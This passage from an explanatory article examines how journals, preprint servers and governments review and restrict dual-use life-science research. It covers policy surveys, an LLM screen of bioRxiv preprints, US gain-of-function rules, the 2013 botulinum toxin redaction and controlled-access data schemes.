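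The two servers screen for dangerous material. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the National Academies workshop that they review submissions more closely as the apparent risk rises, much as the ASM does. But he described their evaluation as much looser than a clinical journal's, and wanted more resources for it and a process for recognising worrying submissions. Staff at Dryad, a repository for research data, check every submission for sensitive or private material. When Dryad decides against publishing a dataset, it refers the authors to repositories with more controlled access. Journals can rarely offer a similar alternative when they refuse a paper.

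### How common security review is

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues wrote to a random sample of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers and 9 (5.8%) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years, Holtcamp reported. Journals with no interest in the subject were probably the least likely to reply, so the true shares may have been lower. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a "dual-use policy" meant running two kinds of peer review.

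Patrone and colleagues (2012) surveyed 127 chief editors in 27 countries online. Eleven had experience of security review, and none had ever refused a paper on security grounds. About 95 (74.8%), most of whom had no experience of such review, agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider security risks, but there was little agreement on how to do it.

If dual-use papers are rare, it is not surprising that journals have little experience reviewing them. Holtcamp also describes two studies of American research records from the same period. In one, reviewers screened 3,444 progress summaries submitted to the NIH and marked 2.9%, about 100, as having dual-use potential. In the other, reviewers marked 1.6% of 734 registration documents, about 12, as possible dual-use research of concern (DURC), but concluded after a closer reading that none could readily be used to harm the public. The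 journal *Environmental Health Perspectives* added a dual-use statement to its instructions for authors in 2010, and two years later had not received a paper that needed it.

Hurst and Bobier (2025) read journals' published policies instead of asking editors. They chose leading journals by citation and ranking measures. About half of the life-science journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22% of the artificial intelligence journals.

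Policies may well have spread among life-science journals, but these studies cannot show by how much. The figures of 8% and, little more than a decade later, 50% come from different kinds of samples. Resnik's team sampled journals of every rank, while Hurst and Bobier looked at the top ones, which have more staff and attract more attention. Large publishers also write a single policy for many titles, so one company's decision can change the count for dozens of journals. Patrone's team measured editors' experience rather than whether journals had policies.

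Counting written policies may also miss what journals do informally. For *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (2023), Greene, Brink and colleagues approached 33 organisations that seemed to manage biological risks, and completed case studies with only nine. They found that organisations with established practices rarely document them formally and hesitate to describe them in public.

### Measuring what reaches preprint servers

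Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to find out how much sensitive material authors post on bioRxiv. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and kept the 2,361 whose titles or abstracts contained certain pathogen names, techniques or policy terms. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, three times each. The team flagged the 232 preprints that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion, including 114 that met at least one criterion for dual-use research of concern (DURC).

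The 23% figure applies only to papers that the team had already selected for their vocabulary. If the 1,361 unscored papers resembled the scored ones, flagged preprints would make up about 1% of the whole collection.

Even that 1% is not a count of dangerous papers, because the model saw only titles and abstracts, which rarely contain the methods someone would need to repeat the work. The team also did not have people check the model's scores on a large scale. On more than half of the criteria, GPT-4.1's three scores for the same paper did not agree well enough even for exploratory research. The scores also depended heavily on the model, averaging 1.16 for the selected papers with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with a second model. The paper is also inconsistent about what its fourth criterion measured, listing altered host range in the chart of results but enhanced transmissibility in the table on reliability.

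As a check, the team had the models score 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had not picked up, and the scores were close to zero. So the method can distinguish pathogen research from other biology. Journals and servers also need to know whether it can distinguish risky pathogen research from harmless pathogen research, and testing that would require experts to judge the same papers. Until then, screeners could use such a tool to choose what to read first, but they should not use it to decide what to post.

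### International coordination and US rules

On 30 September 2025 the WHO brought together representatives of major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher. They compared author declarations, expert review and how journals escalate difficult cases. According to the WHO's meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*, they were concerned about differing definitions, researchers' lack of awareness and alternative routes to publication. They concluded that journals should assess papers in more similar ways, find more expertise in emerging fields, and manage sensitive data and code better. At the 2011 meeting, editors had agreed almost unanimously that a single policy for all journals would be problematic. The WHO group's aim was more modest, but it suggests that editors now see more of a drawback in each journal following its own approach, which lets a paper refused by one journal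 go to the one with the weakest review.

Governments can also act before a manuscript exists. Under the 2012 US policy, if a funding agency and a researcher could not agree on a plan to reduce the risk, the agency could classify the work, end the funding or ask the researcher to redact publications voluntarily. A broader policy issued in 2024 applied mainly to federally funded work and left the first assessment of risk to each project's lead scientist.

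In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, and called for a new policy. The order also directed the White House science office to develop a strategy for research that receives no federal money, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

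On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier policy. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent body to review work that might produce such results before it can be funded. Scientists applying for federal grants must state in writing whether their project falls into either category. If the project might produce such results, they and their institution must weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent dangerous results, and the institution must check the plan at least once a year. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the suspension continues until they have done so and the review system is running.

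Under the policy, journals "should consider establishing review procedures" for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work, and editors "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly than usual. Neither step is required. Authors have a firmer duty, but only if a journal tells them to identify such research in their cover letters. They must then describe the precautions they took, any limits on information that their funder imposed, and whether their institution reviewed the work. A journal that does not ask may learn none of this, unless the project's safety plan requires the researchers to notify the publisher before they submit. The policy lists such notice as one possible safeguard.

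ASPR (2026), the preparedness agency within HHS, says on a web page introducing the policy that the government does not intend to impede researchers' ability to publish. The policy directs research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but gives no official the power to stop a journal from printing a paper.

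## Why editors favour publishing, and the objections

Editors nearly always publish the dual-use papers they receive. They give several reasons, but most of these reasons support something narrower than full publication.

### Verification

K. Satyanarayana, a journal editor, argues in *Dual dual-use research of concern* that papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, because scientific progress and national security both depend on independent verification. The 2003 statement made much the same commitment. If nobody can check a frightening result, a government may spend years preparing for a threat that does not exist.

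A few competent laboratories are enough to check a result, so the need for verification supports giving the full method to some laboratories, not to everyone. Defenders of full publication reply that ordinary readers also need the data, because the data are the evidence for the paper's conclusions. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) lists this among the usual arguments against redaction. It is a fair point, but readers already accept similar restrictions in medicine, where often only approved researchers can see the patient records behind a study.

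### Vaccines, surveillance and defence

Imperiale and Casadevall, who have both edited the microbiology journal *mBio*, wrote in 2018 that information and knowledge are the best defences against new infectious threats. For example, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that some experts thought the 2001 mousepox paper had helped biosecurity, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs. Others thought that the paper only created danger and that the journal should not have published it.

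Critics object that the benefits are speculative. Imperiale and Casadevall concede that nobody can measure the value of such research at the time, and that estimates of the risk differ widely. The mousepox example is also weaker than it seems, because the people who went on to develop drugs mainly needed the warning, which a redacted paper could have given them. Flu surveillance is a better case for publishing details, since laboratories have to know which changes to look for, but only the laboratories doing the surveillance need those details. Only the benefit Bruce Alberts hopes for, ideas from unexpected sources, requires publishing to everyone, and it is the hardest to predict.

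### Leaks and rediscovery

In 2012, *Nature*'s editors, under Philip Campbell, doubted that university laboratories would keep withheld details secret for long. Even if the laboratories did, another group might make the same discovery independently.

Lewis and colleagues reply that this depends on who might misuse the information. A few sophisticated groups, such as state weapons programmes, probably know an easily discovered fact already or could find it themselves, so withholding it mostly hurts defenders. But publishing even such a fact can be risky if the worry is a large number of unskilled people, because many of them could not have found it on their own. Temporary secrecy can also give vaccine and drug developers a head start, as Paul Keim hoped it would in the H5N1 case.

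But Lewis and colleagues also warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire. A public argument over whether to release a result draws attention to it and reveals to hostile readers which approaches experts fear most. This is a reason to decide early and quietly, which editors can rarely do once authors have presented their work at a conference.

### The lack of a system for sharing details

Arturo Casadevall, then editor of *mBio* and a member of the NSABB, had seen the H5N1 access plan fail. He said in NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) that it was unclear how scientists who needed a finding would get access to it if it was too sensitive to release.

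Keim thought the problem was solvable. He pointed out that health care and finance routinely protect sensitive information, and argued that science should be able to do so too. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank knows its customers, whereas a journal would have to judge strangers around the world. Still, the lack of a system is a practical obstacle. Editors can justify publishing in full while they have nowhere to send withheld details, but not once somebody builds a system that works.

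### Whether the journal comes too late

Valda Vinson of *Science* told the 2025 National Academies workshop that journals are the last step in the process, and that risk assessment and access controls need to come before authors submit a paper. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press agreed that funders and researchers should ideally discuss the risks while they can still change the research plan. Michael Imperiale called the publication stage "way too late" to stop anything. He hoped better training would also discourage authors from submitting to one journal after another until one agreed to publish.

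Earlier review cannot catch everything, because experiments produce surprises, as the mousepox work did. It is also unclear who would do the reviewing. At the same workshop, Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds research, said that funders are less able to analyse risks than the researchers who know the work. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that government funders had the motivation or expertise to analyse them alone. Imperiale thought researchers were often too optimistic about their own work to see its dangers. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad did not want researchers to have to run an access system.

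The timing argument therefore shows that funders and institutions should look for risks first, but not that journals can stop looking. Sever himself said that journals can and should be gatekeepers for information that should not circulate widely. A March 2026 article in *PLOS Biology* also called on journals to act more as gatekeepers. Imperiale described several imperfect layers of control, which would leave room for a check at the journal.

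### The critics' general case

Critics also object more broadly that publication is irreversible. One participant at the National Academies workshop called this "a fundamental asymmetry", because people can revisit a decision to withhold something but not a decision to release it. Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it would do more damage than overestimating it. Under the 2003 statement, by contrast, an editor who is unsure publishes. But withholding also causes losses that nobody can recover, such as the years in which other laboratories could have been working on a treatment.

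Editors also benefit from publishing, because striking papers bring a journal readers and citations, and a paper that alarms security experts is usually striking. Authors have even less reason to withhold their work, since universities seldom give tenure for unpublished research. A long record of publishing almost everything is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because self-interest would have produced the same record. This does not show that any particular decision was wrong.

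Few people can judge the risk of misuse, and editors find even the definition of DURC hard to apply. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, proposed a national board with access to security information to help, but in 2018 they reported that no such body existed. Reviewers who lack this expertise may approve a dangerous paper or block a harmless one, so the shortage does not clearly favour either side.

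In 2025 Imperiale went further and questioned whether total openness should remain the default in science. He accepted that openness had brought great benefits, but argued that potentially dangerous work now costs less and many more people can do it. He pointed to the controls on human-subjects data as a precedent, but admitted, "I don't know how this kind of system would work". Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that science should stay open by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. Both would restrict some material, so they differ mainly over how to handle uncertain cases.

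### The botulinum toxin papers

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by Stephen Arnon's group at the California Department of Public Health. The group believed it had found the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, in a sample from a baby with botulism. It named the toxin type H and reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and Arnon feared that someone could use the new type's genetic sequence to make a weapon, so he asked to leave the sequence out. The journal agreed and waived its rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database.

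David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, said in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* that the editors had discussed the matter at length and thought the discovery important enough to publish without the sequence. They planned to add it once an antitoxin existed. One of the journal's referees had advised against this. The referee agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the paper had little value without it and suggested waiting a year or two to publish everything. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 studies, also questioned the timing in an article by Helen Branswell, asking "Why rush now?" Hooper answered that the scientific community needed to know.

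Casadevall, Enquist, Imperiale, Keim, Michael Osterholm and a sixth colleague praised the redaction as responsible publishing. They knew of no earlier life sciences paper that a journal had redacted over security concerns. But they also asked how other scientists would get the data, who would count as a responsible scientist, and when the withholding would end, none of which the journal had settled.

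Accounts also differed on who had made the decision. The journal stated in an editorial that a government committee had reviewed the manuscripts and approved their submission. Korch (2014) corrected this on behalf of HHS in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. Officials had talked with Arnon but had not seen the manuscripts or recommended withholding the sequence. Hooper told NPR that the journal took no part in those talks, so the editors evidently learned the government's position second-hand.

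The secrecy hindered other researchers. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School repeatedly asked Arnon for the sequence. He said that even part of it would have improved diagnosis worldwide, because without it laboratory tests could not identify patients poisoned by the new toxin. That weakens Hooper's case for publishing quickly, since doctors were warned about a toxin they could not test for. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, also failed to get the sequence or the bacterial strain. In a letter to the journal, Johnson (2014) objected that other laboratories could not evaluate the discovery without them. The editors replied that they had never meant to keep the data from reputable scientists and had expected the authors to share it, but they had apparently not made sharing a condition of publication.

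The redaction did not cause all of the delay. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the strain in 2011, two years before the papers came out, and received it only in January 2014. Officials wanted to test whether the antitoxin in the national stockpile would work against it. Publishing the sequence would not by itself have given them the strain, which Arnon could have shared without publishing anything.

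The alarm turned out to be largely false. By December 2014 CDC scientists had found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked, according to Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, as Rummel had suspected. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the Californian group might have got a different result because it used an older and possibly weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence that month.

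Supporters of openness can argue that the error lasted so long because outsiders could not check the claim. Those who favour withholding can reply that the editors acted sensibly on what they knew, that the public got the warning, and that scientists released the sequence once it seemed safe. Keim drew on both arguments in a 2015 commentary. He thought the journal had found "an effective solution", but that other laboratories should have received the strain sooner and that the authors could have shared the sequence confidentially. He considered it unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons when public health was at stake.

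The editors could not have known that the antitoxin worked, so the outcome does not show that they were wrong to worry. A better criticism is that they withheld the sequence because the toxin was supposedly untreatable, and that withholding it made this claim harder to test. A few expert laboratories with the strain were enough to find the mistake, so the case does not show that the editors should have published the sequence for everyone. Lewis and colleagues thought the toxin was more likely to be used as a weapon of terror than to cause a global catastrophe, and concluded that the balance might favour at least limited disclosure.

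### A controlled-access scheme in practice

Keim had suggested that a third party without a stake in the research could hold such data, or that the restriction could expire on a fixed date. In October 2025, a *Science* paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, put something close to the first idea into practice. The researchers studied the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous material. They found that it could not reliably detect some proteins redesigned by other software, and they helped develop and deploy fixes that greatly improved detection.

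The authors published the general finding and placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by the project's leader, Eric Horvitz, explains the scheme. Researchers apply to IBBIS with their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise before they receive any data.

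This solves some of the problems that defeated the H5N1 plan, because there was a custodian and a way to apply. It was also an easier case, because the team had strengthened the screening before the paper came out, whereas nobody could have protected the world's population against a flu virus in the same way. The committee still has to decide who counts as legitimate.

Deciding what to withhold was also difficult. Co-author James Diggans, of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told the National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions of an earlier report on the same project had varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, he said, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. He added that nobody could settle such disagreements by making the proteins to see whether they would work as weapons.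 He wanted more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant hazard.

His account suggests that a review that requires unanimity will usually withhold too much, at least by the standards of its average member. The question reviewers are asked may also matter. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes protein-design software, said its outside experts had agreed fairly easily on a release after the company asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones. That focus makes agreement easier, but it could also lead reviewers to overlook a danger that is still some years away.

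### Restricting data before anyone writes a paper

A proposal in *Science* in February 2026 would restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Judd (2026) notes in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium that the American select-agent programme controls who may physically possess the listed pathogens and toxins, but not who may see their genetic sequences. A restriction on data could therefore cover material that neither that programme nor a journal's review of a single manuscript would reach. It would also have to work across many collections, because several federal agencies run their own databases under different rules.

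Speakers at the 2025 workshop had already raised the main difficulties with access controls of this kind. Vinson worried about fairness and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, favoured tiered access but warned that it would cost more than independent academics and small companies could afford. She thought governments would have to help pay. Brase doubted that anyone could enforce the tiers, because "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control".

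Keeping the restricted set small would ease the first two problems, since fewer scientists would need to apply for access and there would be less data to guard. It would not help much with the problem Brase raised, because one careless or dishonest user could still release everything in the set. A small set could also leave out data that become dangerous only in combination, a risk that most of the workshop's participants stressed.
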